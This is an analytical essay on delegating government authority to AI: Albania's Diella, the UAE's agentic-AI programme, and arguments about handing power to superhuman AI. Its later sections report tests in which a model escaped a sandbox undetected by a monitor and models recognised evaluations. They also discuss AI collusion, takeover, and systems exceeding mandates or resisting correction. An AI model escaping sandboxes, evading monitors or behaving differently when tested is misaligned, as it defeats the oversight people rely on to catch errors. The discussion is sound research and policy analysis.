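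This confusion can arise even while Diella has no real power. The decree makes Rama responsible, but far more people have seen the avatar than have read the decree. After a scandal, the government could announce that it was replacing Diella with an improved version, which might look like dismissing a minister even though no politician would lose a post.

A dispute over Diella's face shows that responsibility lies with the government. The actor Anila Bisha had agreed to lend her face and voice to the e-Albania assistant. In 2026 she took the government to court, alleging that it had used them to create the minister without her permission. The government denies misusing Bisha's likeness, but it has to answer the claim because Diella has no legal existence.

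In October 2025 Rama announced 83 further AI assistants for members of parliament, all connected to Diella. This could make parliament's position more awkward, because members who relied on the assistants would be using a system run by the government to help them supervise it.

For now, Rama could abolish the ministerial title and public bodies would continue to buy things much as before. Reversing the change would become harder if those bodies came to rely on the new system and let their procurement staff go. That risk is more immediate in programmes that move operational decisions to AI agents, such as the United Arab Emirates' programme.

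## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half its government on AI agents

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler. In April 2026 it announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. It has set a deadline for every federal ministry and assesses ministers on how quickly they adopt the technology. The plan goes much further than Albania's earlier step of giving one AI system a title but almost no decisions to make.

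### The April decision and the May framework

The official English name for the technology is "agentic AI". The Arabic name means "assistant AI", which suggests a more modest role. But in April the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, called for "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he wanted systems that could act without human intervention, evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time. In the benefit agency example, this would be the third stage, where the system decides alone, and perhaps the fourth, where it also revises the rules.

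Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister and the president's brother, oversees the programme. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the task force that runs it.

Under a framework the Cabinet approved in May, each ministry or federal entity forms a team led by its own minister or head, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The teams must move at least half of federal services and operations to AI agents, and they set the targets and indicators for judging the change. The Cabinet also approved a first list of services to convert and a plan to train all 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits.

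In a speech on 20 May, reported in Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), Al Gergawi said the programme has five tracks, each with a named leader: training, technology and data, internal operations, strategy, and public services. The operations track covers human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit. Including internal audit is sensitive because auditors would ordinarily check whether the other agents were working properly.

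### What the government has deployed

The government launched its first four agents in May. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mainly as help for staff:

- The procurement agent supports purchasing teams and speeds up their work.
- The tax auditing agent helps to verify data and review tax cases.
- The customer service agent finds information for employees who deal with the public.
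- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems.

These descriptions fit the first stage, in which a system advises an official who decides. The tax agent would have much more influence if it also chose whom to audit, but the announcement leaves that unclear. Al Gergawi said his own ministry was already using about 140 AI assistants. It is hard to judge their authority from that number, since an assistant might only draft letters.

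In June the government announced 90-day "sprints" in which 50 federal entities would develop agents. But in September a ministerial council heard that the first phase had consisted of building skills, surveying the government's work and setting priorities. The ministries' proposed projects would start in the next phase, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026).

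On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the whole programme and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal entities will build and run their agents. It also approved the rollout of Mira, an assistant that will let people request government services in their own language from March 2027. All federal entities must connect their services to Mira on the Cabinet's timetable (Gulf News, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). Two days later, 17 technology partners joined FedAI, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

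The November announcements restated the 50% target but did not give the share that agents had already reached, although nearly a third of the two-year period had passed.

### How the 50% is counted

The target's wording has changed several times. In April it covered sectors, services and operations. Al Gergawi's speech set separate 50% targets for services and for internal operations. By August the target covered "operations, services, and tasks", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

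The expected degree of autonomy has also varied. In May, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) described models "making decisions independently", but the November strategy refers to models "supported by Agentic AI". An agent can support a process in which officials still make every decision, so the November target would be easier to meet. The November wording may be loose drafting rather than a change of policy. In September, the federal portal of the UAE Government (2026), which gives the deadline as 2028, still said that the systems would make decisions.

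The announcements also don't specify how to weigh one service against another. Suppose a ministry has ten services, nine that receive 1,000 applications a year each and one that receives 91,000. Moving five small services to agents would convert 50% of the services but only 5% of the applications. Moving only the large one would convert 10% of the services and 91% of the applications. A minister in a hurry has good reason to begin with the small services, which is also safer, but the headline figure could then be a very poor measure of how much authority had moved.

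The accuracy target is harder still to interpret. The November strategy aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. If 80% of decisions are correct today, a 90% increase would make 152% of them correct, which is impossible. The target might instead mean 90% fewer errors, which would raise the share of correct decisions from 80% to 98%. That would be a worthwhile goal, but checking it requires officials' error rate from before the government introduced the agents, which the government has not published.

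### "Human leads, AI enables"

On 9 August the programme expanded into policy-making. More than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using AI agents in seven areas, including policies, foresight, government structures and performance. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) reported that the work would follow the principle "human leads, AI enables". The workshop also covered a framework for classifying tasks. Its categories are still unpublished, but the framework matters more than the slogan if it separates the tasks an agent may finish alone from those an official must decide.

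Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister who leads this track, also has to meet a speed target. In May, Al Gergawi said the track would make complex decisions ten times faster. Suppose such a decision now takes 30 working days, and a senior official spends five of them reading the evidence and asking questions. At ten times the speed, the whole decision would take three days, so even if the agents did everything else instantly, the official would have only three days for work that now takes five.

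The November strategy aims to cut the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies by at least 50%. Under that target, the same decision could take 15 days, and the official would still have five of them. This target is much easier to reconcile with human leadership.

AI also has an advisory role at the top of government. GovConExec reported that Sheikh Mohammed decided in 2025 to make a national AI system an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that he launched a Cabinet AI adviser in September 2026. The same month, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting using an agentic platform. *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (The National, 2026) reports that the platform shaped the discussion. Such systems have no formal power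 to decide, but their influence could be large if ministers rarely see a competing analysis.

### What an adoption target rewards

Throughout the two-year programme, the government assesses ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt AI agents, their speed in applying the new standards and their command of AI tools. Employees' promotions, appointments and evaluations depend partly on the training.

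There is a sensible argument for setting such a target. An official who introduces a new system may take the blame if it fails and get little credit if it works, so doing nothing is often safest. A target backed by the prime minister makes delay risky too.

Adoption is much easier to measure than good decisions. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer rewards only the measurable part of a job, employees neglect the rest. In the early 2000s, for example, the government wanted England's ambulance services to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit (Bevan and Hood, 2006). A UAE ministry could do something similar by relabelling an existing online form as an agent.

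Suppose a director general discovers that a licensing agent is rejecting sound applications. Pausing it would immediately lower her entity's adoption figure, which her superiors would notice, while leaving it running would harm applicants, most of whom would not know that the agent had made a mistake. The published criteria give her no credit for pausing or withdrawing a system. Her superiors might still praise her judgement in private, and under the April announcement the programme is to expand on the basis of continuous performance and impact assessment. But the indicators are set by her entity's own team, which works under a minister whom the government is assessing on adoption.

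The government has also made the same minister responsible for promoting and supervising AI. In June it created a federal authority that brings AI oversight, digital government and data regulation under one minister, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). That minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, also leads the programme's technology track. One authority can coordinate standards better than several, but Al Olama might have to report the failure of systems he is responsible for promoting.

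A testing laboratory that opened in October has a similar conflict. Al Bayan's *حكومة الإمارات تطلق مختبر تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد في الخدمات الحكومية* (2026) reports that the laboratory tests services with members of the public and approves them before launch and expansion. But the laboratory belongs to the committee that has to meet the 50% target, and one of the laboratory's aims is to get services ready for launch sooner.

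### Safeguards in the published framework

The most detailed protections for individuals come from a design guide that the programme's national committee issued in August. Al Bayan's *الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد تطلق دليلاً موحداً لتصميم خدمات حكومية* (2026) lists its main principles. An agent should explain the steps to the user and get consent before acting. When necessary, it should pass the case and its full record to a suitable employee so that the user does not have to start again. Users should also be able to ask questions, correct mistakes and object.

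In the same month, the committee launched operating rules for the programme, which Aletihad's *الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد تُطلق نظام عمل مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026) described as a unified framework for governing its implementation. These rules and the guide may contain more than the official announcements, which leave the following gaps.

| Safeguard | Announced | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
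| Named responsible official | Leaders of the programme and its tracks; a minister or head for each entity's team | Who answers for a particular decision by an agent |
| Route of appeal | Users can question, correct or object | Who decides an objection, by when, and whether the decision is suspended meanwhile |
| Manual fallback | Handover to an employee when needed | Whether people can avoid the agent entirely, and how services would run during a long failure |
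| Conditions for withdrawal | Testing before launch and expansion; continuous assessment | The error rate or event that would pause or end an agent's use |

The UAE is clearer than Albania about who is politically responsible, because a minister or head leads each entity's team. Its plan is weaker on complaints. People may still be able to use existing complaint procedures and courts, but an objection that returns to the same agent would be of little use. Consent also protects only people who have asked the government for something. A company that a tax agent flags for audit has not requested the audit and cannot refuse it.

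A mistake could also spread from one service to another. In April the Cabinet made digital records the official source of core data and approved a policy of collecting information once and sharing it between entities. This saves people from submitting the same document repeatedly, but if the shared record is wrong, several agents may act on it. The right to correct a record therefore has to work across all of them.

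The manual fallback may become more important once Mira is running. The headline of Aletihad's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) calls it the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. Mira might still connect people to a telephone line or a counter, but if it does not, those who cannot use it could face the same difficulty as South Africans who could apply for a grant only online. Al Gergawi also hopes the 80,000 trained employees will be as productive as 800,000. If they are, they could do only a tenth of that work without the agents.

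In May the Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care that will cover liability and patients' rights. It did not announce an equivalent law for agents that handle permits, taxes or benefits.

### Support without competitive elections

The rulers of the seven emirates choose the UAE's president and appoint half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council, an advisory assembly. Citizens whom the rulers have selected as voters elect the other half. Most residents are foreign nationals and cannot vote. A programme like this therefore cannot obtain much input legitimacy through elections.

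Johannes Gerschewski argued in *The Three Pillars of Stability* (2013) that autocracies last by combining legitimation, repression and co-optation. He divided legitimation into specific support, which people give in return for what a government delivers, and diffuse support, which they give to what it stands for. The AI programme could attract both. Faster permits would earn specific support, a form of output legitimacy, and the claim that the programme is a world first could earn diffuse support by appealing to national pride. That pride may last through a few bad results, but once leaders have celebrated the programme as a world first, pausing it would look like a national failure.

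Repression limits what the government can learn about mistakes, even if no agent takes part in policing. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life imprisonment after a mass trial of government critics. People who fear punishment are less likely to publicise an official mistake, so a lack of public complaints would be weak evidence that the agents were working well.

Gerschewski describes co-optation as tying influential people to the regime through posts or favours. Federal employees' careers now depend partly on the programme, and technology companies have an interest in keeping it going. Members of the public who test services in the laboratory, by contrast, can suggest improvements but have no announced power to stop a launch. Their role resembles what Selznick called formal co-optation.

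In *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007), Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski argued that autocrats who need cooperation from people outside the ruling group use legislatures and parties to bargain with them over policy. Rulers who offered less room for bargaining than their circumstances required tended to lose power sooner. Rulers with income from oil or minerals needed less cooperation, which helps explain why a rich monarchy could manage with a consultative assembly. The study is better evidence about political survival than about public consent, because a ruler can stay in office for decades without the public regarding his power as justified.

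The Federal National Council allows some bargaining. In July 2026 the ministerial council that reviews the AI programme also considered the assembly's requests on health insurance and jobs for citizens in private firms, according to Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026). It considered recommendations on several other subjects, including statistics and open data, but none of the reported recommendations concerned AI agents. The programme therefore seems to rest mainly on its expected results, national prestige and the interests of the people running it.

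The government also has to compete for foreign professionals and investors, who can leave if services deteriorate, so it has a strong reason to listen to them. Low-paid migrant workers whose residence permits depend on an employer have much less leverage.

### The government's case and the evidence so far

The government's best argument is that agents would spare people much of the work of using public services. Mohammed bin Taliah, who leads the services track, pointed out that an applicant now has to find the right service, learn which entity runs it, gather documents and follow the case to the end. Under the new model, people would say what they needed and an agent would do the rest. This could make a large difference in a country whose residents speak many languages. Bin Taliah also wants to judge an agent by whether it completes the service, which is a better test than how widely a ministry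 has adopted agents.

Officials also expect lower costs and faster decisions, and can point to twenty years of experience with digital services. The November strategy aims to keep at least 90% of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure. That could make the state less dependent on any one vendor, although outside partners will still provide much of the technology. Al Olama argues that governments that move early will lead international rankings while others fall further behind.

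The independent figures that supporters cite measure how widely AI is used, not whether federal agents decide cases correctly. Al Gergawi quoted a Microsoft report that put AI adoption in the UAE above 70%, the highest rate in the world. Middle East AI News cited a Confluent survey in which 38% of UAE firms were running AI agents in production, compared with 32% worldwide. Processing times, costs per case and the share of decisions that officials later reversed would be more useful, especially if the government also published them for the period before it introduced the agents.

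Critics doubt that anyone outside the government could discover a serious failure. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* warns that autonomous systems make errors, can amplify bias, and would face little oversight in a country without democratic checks and with limited press freedom. Weak outside scrutiny makes errors and bias harder to find. Even in Australia, which had tribunals, an ombudsman and a free press, Robodebt ran for more than four years before the government suspended it.

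The UAE's leaders could suspend a faulty agent much faster than that, because they would not need a new law or a parliamentary majority. But they would first have to learn of the fault, largely from officials they are assessing on how quickly the agents are adopted.

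## Proposals to give authority to AI more capable than its overseers

An official in the United Arab Emirates can still check an AI agent that handles licensing by deciding some of the applications herself and comparing the results. Writers on AI safety and political theory have considered a harder case, in which AI systems are so much better than people at the work of government that no official could check them this way. No such institution exists, so the evidence consists of arguments, a formal model and tests of current AI systems. In this literature, a "handoff" is the point at which people let AI systems make important decisions, or rely on them without an effective check.

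### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and treats both as matters of degree. People hand over trust when AI systems could seriously harm them and only the systems' own restraint prevents it. They hand over decisions when AI systems make the choices in practice, even if a person still has to approve each one.

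People can hand over trust to an AI while still making the decisions themselves. Kokotajlo's example comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which thousands of copies of one system run in a company's data centres, help secure the company's network and design their own successor. The copies could probably seize control, but for months executives and politicians continue to argue about policy and give orders, and the AI obeys them.

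Handing decisions to AI systems without trusting them is harder to picture. The systems would have to make all the important choices while other systems and human monitors watched them closely enough that an attempt to take over would fail. A small-scale version is easier to imagine. A benefit agency could let an AI system decide every claim, but cap the total it may award each day and have caseworkers decide a random sample again from scratch, so that the system could not do much damage before somebody noticed.

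Requiring human approval does not keep humans in control of decisions. Kokotajlo compares the approver to a child king whose vizier runs the kingdom. The king has the legal authority, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war. A commenter on the post added that a president who makes every decision from an AI system's briefings may have given up control in much the same way.

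Another commenter thought the idea of handing over trust was too vague. A company's employees could destroy it by acting together, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed over trust. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight exists and whether one AI system or several hold power. This is a fair objection to treating a handoff as something that happens on a particular date. The distinction is still useful, because a promise that a human will approve everything doesn't protect against a system that could ignore the human.

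### The case for handing over

The main argument for a handoff is that it would produce better results. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can aim for honesty and compassion, while human evolution had no such aim. If technology changes very quickly, governments may also face decisions they cannot study in time.

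The essay proposes that these systems be "morally reflective", meaning that they examine moral arguments and change their aims when they find good reasons to. Past societies committed grave wrongs that most of their members did not recognise, and ours probably does too. An AI system that copied present opinion would preserve our errors.

Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for giving AI systems authority. People should first have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. The systems should also be far more intelligent than people, excellent at philosophy, stable in their preferences and willing to revise their values, and they should have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. For a time, people would make the most important decisions with AI advice.

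The essay argues that stopping there and keeping humans in charge would be a mistake, because a human veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. It also argues that people would tend to reject the advice that mattered most, since the moral errors that persist are often the ones they least want to correct.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives this argument some support. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people to act on reasons they already have. For example, a factory owner has good reason not to poison a river but may not know how much of a chemical is safe. Obeying a competent regulator's limit helps her avoid poisoning the river, even if she does not understand the chemistry.

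Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but points out that Raz required people to be able to judge for themselves how well the authority performs. The factory owner can find out whether fish are dying downstream. A system that was reshaping the whole economy would be much harder to judge, because nobody would know what would have happened without it, and the system might be able to influence the statistics people used to judge it.

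A handoff would also take power from voters. Bentham's Bulldog replies that conscious AI systems may one day vastly outnumber people, and that a government of humans might ignore their interests. If they do outnumber people, giving them political rights would itself pass most decisions to AI. This reply holds only if software can have experiences, which is disputed. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided how to use the rest of space. Bentham's Bulldog further suggests that democratic participation may be valuable only for its results, which opponents deny.

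### Knowing better and having a right to rule

David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better should therefore be in charge. Your doctor may know what you ought to eat, but that gives her no right to control your meals. Similarly, the retired judge in Stone and Mittelstadt's example has no right to decide a case, however able. Because Estlund's objection does not depend on doubting the expert, it would apply even to an AI system that was always right about morality.

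The chess comparison also leaves out people's disagreement about what a budget is for. Everyone can accept that Carlsen's move is better because chess players agree on what counts as winning. A system that could predict the effects of every possible budget would still have to decide how much weight to give to pensioners, children and taxpayers.

Philip Pettit objects to power that nobody can check. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody can interfere arbitrarily in your life. A slave with a kind master is not free, even if the master never gives a harsh order, because the master could. By this standard, an AI system that governed perfectly would still dominate people unless they could effectively challenge and control it.

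Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters in a representative democracy already hand over most decisions. But they can dismiss their representatives at the next election, and they usually know enough about their own lives to tell whether things have gone badly. The comparison would support rule by AI only if people could remove the AI and could tell when they should.

Estlund's and Pettit's arguments leave open whether a handoff could be justified if the alternative were bad enough. Kokotajlo suggests that people might reasonably put AI in charge of some things if an arms race were about to turn into a world war. The case for AI rule would then resemble the case for emergency powers, which is a reason to end the arrangement when the emergency ends.

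### Decisions that need a responsible human

Zeynep Engin and colleagues argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that some decisions belong to a "non-delegable core". These decisions affect fundamental rights, use the state's coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. In the researchers' view, a human with authority must take part in making these decisions, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

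Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That argument weakens if AI systems come to make wiser decisions than people. Engin and colleagues avoid this problem with an argument that does not depend on how good the decisions are. They claim that whoever makes a decision must be able to bear responsibility for it, and that software cannot.

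They answer three objections:

- People write the rules that the AI system follows, so its decisions are really theirs. Engin and colleagues reply that the core contains cases the rules did not foresee, so writing the rules does not amount to deciding those cases.
- A second AI system could review the first. This makes the chain of authority longer, but it still does not end with anyone who can answer for the decision.
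- A well-designed system may be more consistent and easier to challenge than a human bureaucracy. They accept this, and think governments should want these improvements, but reply that it changes the quality of the decisions without changing who answers for them.

The requirement that people decide cases within the core is hard to apply to large public services. A disability benefit affects whether someone can afford to eat, so refusing it could well fall within the core. An agency with a million claims would then need people to decide many of them. Ministers take responsibility for decisions they never see, which suggests that someone can be accountable without taking part in each decision. Engin and colleagues could reply that a lower-ranking official did take part, and that the minister could question that official.

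Human participation can also become a formality, as it did at the Dutch student-grants agency. Engin and colleagues recognise this danger. As a system improves, people have less reason to second-guess it, and deferring to it becomes, in effect, delegation. They think institutions have to be designed to resist this pressure, because it grows as the technology improves.

### Rost's six tests

Rost asks whether even a carefully limited superhuman authority could meet the standards that democracies apply to unelected bodies. In his example, a constitution confines an AI system to one area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Elected governments keep every other power, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that the system honestly tries to do its job, so the failures he finds do not come from hostile AI.

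| Test | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It must explain itself and face consequences | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | The governed can contest and control it | Fails, and needs new political theory |
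| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Government still works if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |

The finding on legitimacy depends on why people cannot follow the system's reasoning. They might only lack tools to inspect it, which engineers may eventually provide, or the reasoning might be beyond human understanding even with full access to it. Rost expects the latter, because a system that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose much of its advantage over them.

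Subsidiarity fails because the system's role would keep growing as it succeeded. Legislatures would see it doing well and vote to give it more work. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards if it had helped. Policy areas also overlap, so a system in charge of one could nearly always find a reason to act in another. Some of these steps would be democratic, but together they would leave elected governments with little to do.

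On corrigibility, Rost compares the system with the dictators whom the Roman Senate appointed in emergencies for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after 16 days, once he had dealt with the crisis. He lived among people who expected him to leave and could have punished him if he had stayed. An AI system would need some other reason to step down. It might want to accept correction, but that would require its developers to have solved the problem of giving AI the right aims. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system so capable. Rost leaves open the possibility that the system would decide for itself that accepting correction was part of governing well.

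His most original point is that the checks on an AI system would all fail together if it became too capable for people to judge its work. Citizens need that ability to assess the system's reasons, a parliament needs it to hold the system to account, and opponents need it to contest the system's decisions. By contrast, if a central bank explains its reasoning poorly, legislators can still see the inflation rate, question its governor and eventually replace her.

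Multiple checks catch more errors when they fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss one serious error in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same error one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three rely on the same judgement, and that judgement is wrong one time in ten, together they still miss one error in ten. Adding a fourth check that relied on it would make no difference.

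Rost considers the objection that he has predetermined the result by applying democratic standards to something that cannot meet them. He answers that the tests give varied results for existing bodies. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for example, while a risk-scoring program used in criminal sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This is a reasonable answer, but his conclusion follows partly from his definitions. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is wide enough to stop the usual checks from working, so the checks fail by definition. Whether a particular system creates such a gap is a separate question, and the answer may differ between tasks. People who could not have designed a vaccine can still count how many patients it protects. Rost therefore suggests confining AI authority to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

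### Whether rival AI systems could check each other

If people cannot judge an AI they have given authority to, other AI systems might do it for them. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that governments act on a plan only when the leading systems from several companies agree on it, while human and AI investigators look for collusion. This would make it harder for a company to sway government decisions by building its own interests into its model.

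Using several rival AI systems would help most with resilience, because government could continue if one failed. It could also improve accountability. An official who cannot find the flaw in a plan may understand it once a rival system points it out, and if the systems openly disagreed, she would at least know that something needed attention.

The benefit of requiring several AI systems to agree depends on the systems failing in different ways. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that institutions relying on shared models or infrastructure may suffer correlated failures. Companies that train on similar data with similar methods may also produce models with the same blind spots. Five systems that agreed for this reason would provide little more assurance than one. Requiring agreement also favours existing policy, even when that policy is doing harm.

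Rival AI systems would do less for legitimacy and non-domination, because people still could not follow the systems' reasoning and the systems together could still overpower them. Kokotajlo counts using rival systems as handing trust to AI collectively, because it fails if they all collude. Engin and colleagues would object that no human answers for the result.

Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. In one of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2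 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs and escaped undetected in about 16%. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complex actions. The newer model was considerably harder to catch in this test, but the result does not show that AI monitoring is useless.

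### How many small delegations could weaken citizens

A handoff need not involve a single decision to put AI in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states treat their citizens fairly well partly because they need them. As AI takes over more work, that need could fade even if no AI system ever sought power. They describe three ways in which states depend on people:

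- Tax: governments that live on taxes from workers have a reason to educate them and listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less.
- Security: soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a ruler cannot afford to anger too many of them. Automated surveillance and weapons would not refuse, and could make protest much less effective.
- Law: human officials use discretion when they apply a statute. If AI drafted, interpreted and enforced the law, citizens might find it hard even to understand.

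Every step could have a sensible justification, such as lower costs, less corruption or competition with other countries. Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Companies that profited from replacing workers could speed this up by spending some of the money on influencing policy and public opinion.

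The best historical evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups. Norway is an important exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the state's source of revenue. But Norway still needed people to staff its ministries, courts and police, and an extensively automated state might not.

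Human officials are also a weaker check than this argument implies. In Australia, Colleen Taylor's warnings did not stop Robodebt. But she could see the problem and report it, and an agency with no caseworkers would lose that chance to catch errors.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating authority to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep real decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these safeguards would weaken together, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

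Bentham's Bulldog thinks the argument for a handoff is a reason not to make it harder for AI to make government decisions, though not a reason against limiting AI that only pursues profit. The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is largely about what would keep a government's aims good once it no longer needed its citizens. Bentham's Bulldog relies on the character of the AI systems, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for individual systems to do what their designers intend.

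### When it is rational to delegate every decision

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how good an AI system must be before a person should delegate to it. In the model, the person is unsure what the system believes and what it values. The model assumes that both choose the option they expect to be best by their own standards, which real people and AI systems often fail to do.

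Suppose first that they have the same values. An earlier theorem shows that the person should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she "totally trusts" the system. For any quantity X and any number t, this means

E[X | the system expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where E is the person's own expectation. If she learned that the system expected a policy to save at least 1,000 lives, she would have to expect at least 1,000 too. The same would have to be true of every other quantity, including ones on which she thought the system was overconfident.

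The condition becomes stricter if her values and the system's may differ. Suppose that, after learning exactly what the system believed and valued, she would prefer one action to another. To delegate every decision, she would need the system to share that preference. The rough reason is that if they disagreed about any two actions, she would do better to keep the choice between those two for herself.

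Delegating a limited class of decisions takes much less. The paper's example is a bet on rain, presented here as a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The person betting thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The system will forecast either 60% or 40%, which she considers equally likely. She believes its forecasts are too cautious, and that rain is certain if the forecast is 60% and impossible if it is 40%.

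If the ticket costs 50 cents, she expects to gain nothing by deciding alone. If she delegates, the system buys only when it forecasts 60%, so she gains 50 cents half the time, or 25 cents on average. At 90 cents the system would never buy, although she would want to if she saw a 60% forecast. But she would not have bought at that price without the forecast either, so she loses nothing by delegating. Delegation is therefore rational at any price, even though she and the system disagree about some bets.

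A capable system may also change which decisions arise, because it has options that people lack. Better options can make a somewhat misaligned system worth using, but even a well-aligned system may not be worth using if its options lead to more dangerous situations.

The result supports giving AI specific tasks more readily than general authority. But the person in the model delegates her own decisions and bears the consequences herself, which is an important difference from government. A minister who delegates benefit claims may save money while claimants bear the errors, so delegating may be rational for the minister but unfair to them.

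### Whether AI would hand power back

The AI systems might themselves choose to end a handoff. They might conclude that it had been a mistake, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger that prompted it was smaller than it seemed. They might finish a limited task, such as ending an arms race, and leave the next choices to humans. Or they might find that continuing would require them to become more powerful, and that they could not guarantee they would still be trustworthy if they did. Even a system with faulty values might be honest enough to report them and step aside. If any of this is likely, governments should keep their human institutions in place during the handoff.

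But institutions can remain formally in place after the people in them have lost the skill to govern. During a handoff, people would mostly answer the AI systems' questions and comment on their proposals, rather than devise policies, choose under pressure and carry out their choices. People learn to judge difficult work largely by doing it, and governments would probably delegate the hardest decisions early, because those take the most time. Officials might go on making competent-sounding comments for years after losing the ability to do the work themselves. If the AI systems performed well, nothing would expose the loss, and paying people to practise would look wasteful.

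Despite this objection, the AI systems could return power successfully by giving it back gradually and training people as they did so. But the return would then depend on the systems' willingness to help as well as their decision to leave. Pettit's objection applies here too, because people who recover their power only when its holder decides to return it are still under that holder's control. Puerto Rico's board already has a milder form of this control, since it certifies its own exit.

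Bentham's Bulldog recommends making an early handoff of authority to AI reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. People would then have a right to take power back without waiting for it to be offered, but they would still need the skills to use that right.

### What a track record shows when models suspect a test

Raz's theory and the condition that AI first prove itself on smaller tasks both depend on people learning from a system's past performance. Recent tests show why this is difficult. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December 2026 findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than anticipated.

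In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Written reasoning may also reveal less than it used to. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

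A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently elsewhere. Suppose a faulty model does something harmful in 1% of the cases it believes are real. If it never recognises a test, the chance that it passes 1,000 tests is about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be excellent evidence against the fault. If it recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, the chance rises to about 61%, and a clean record would be very weak evidence.

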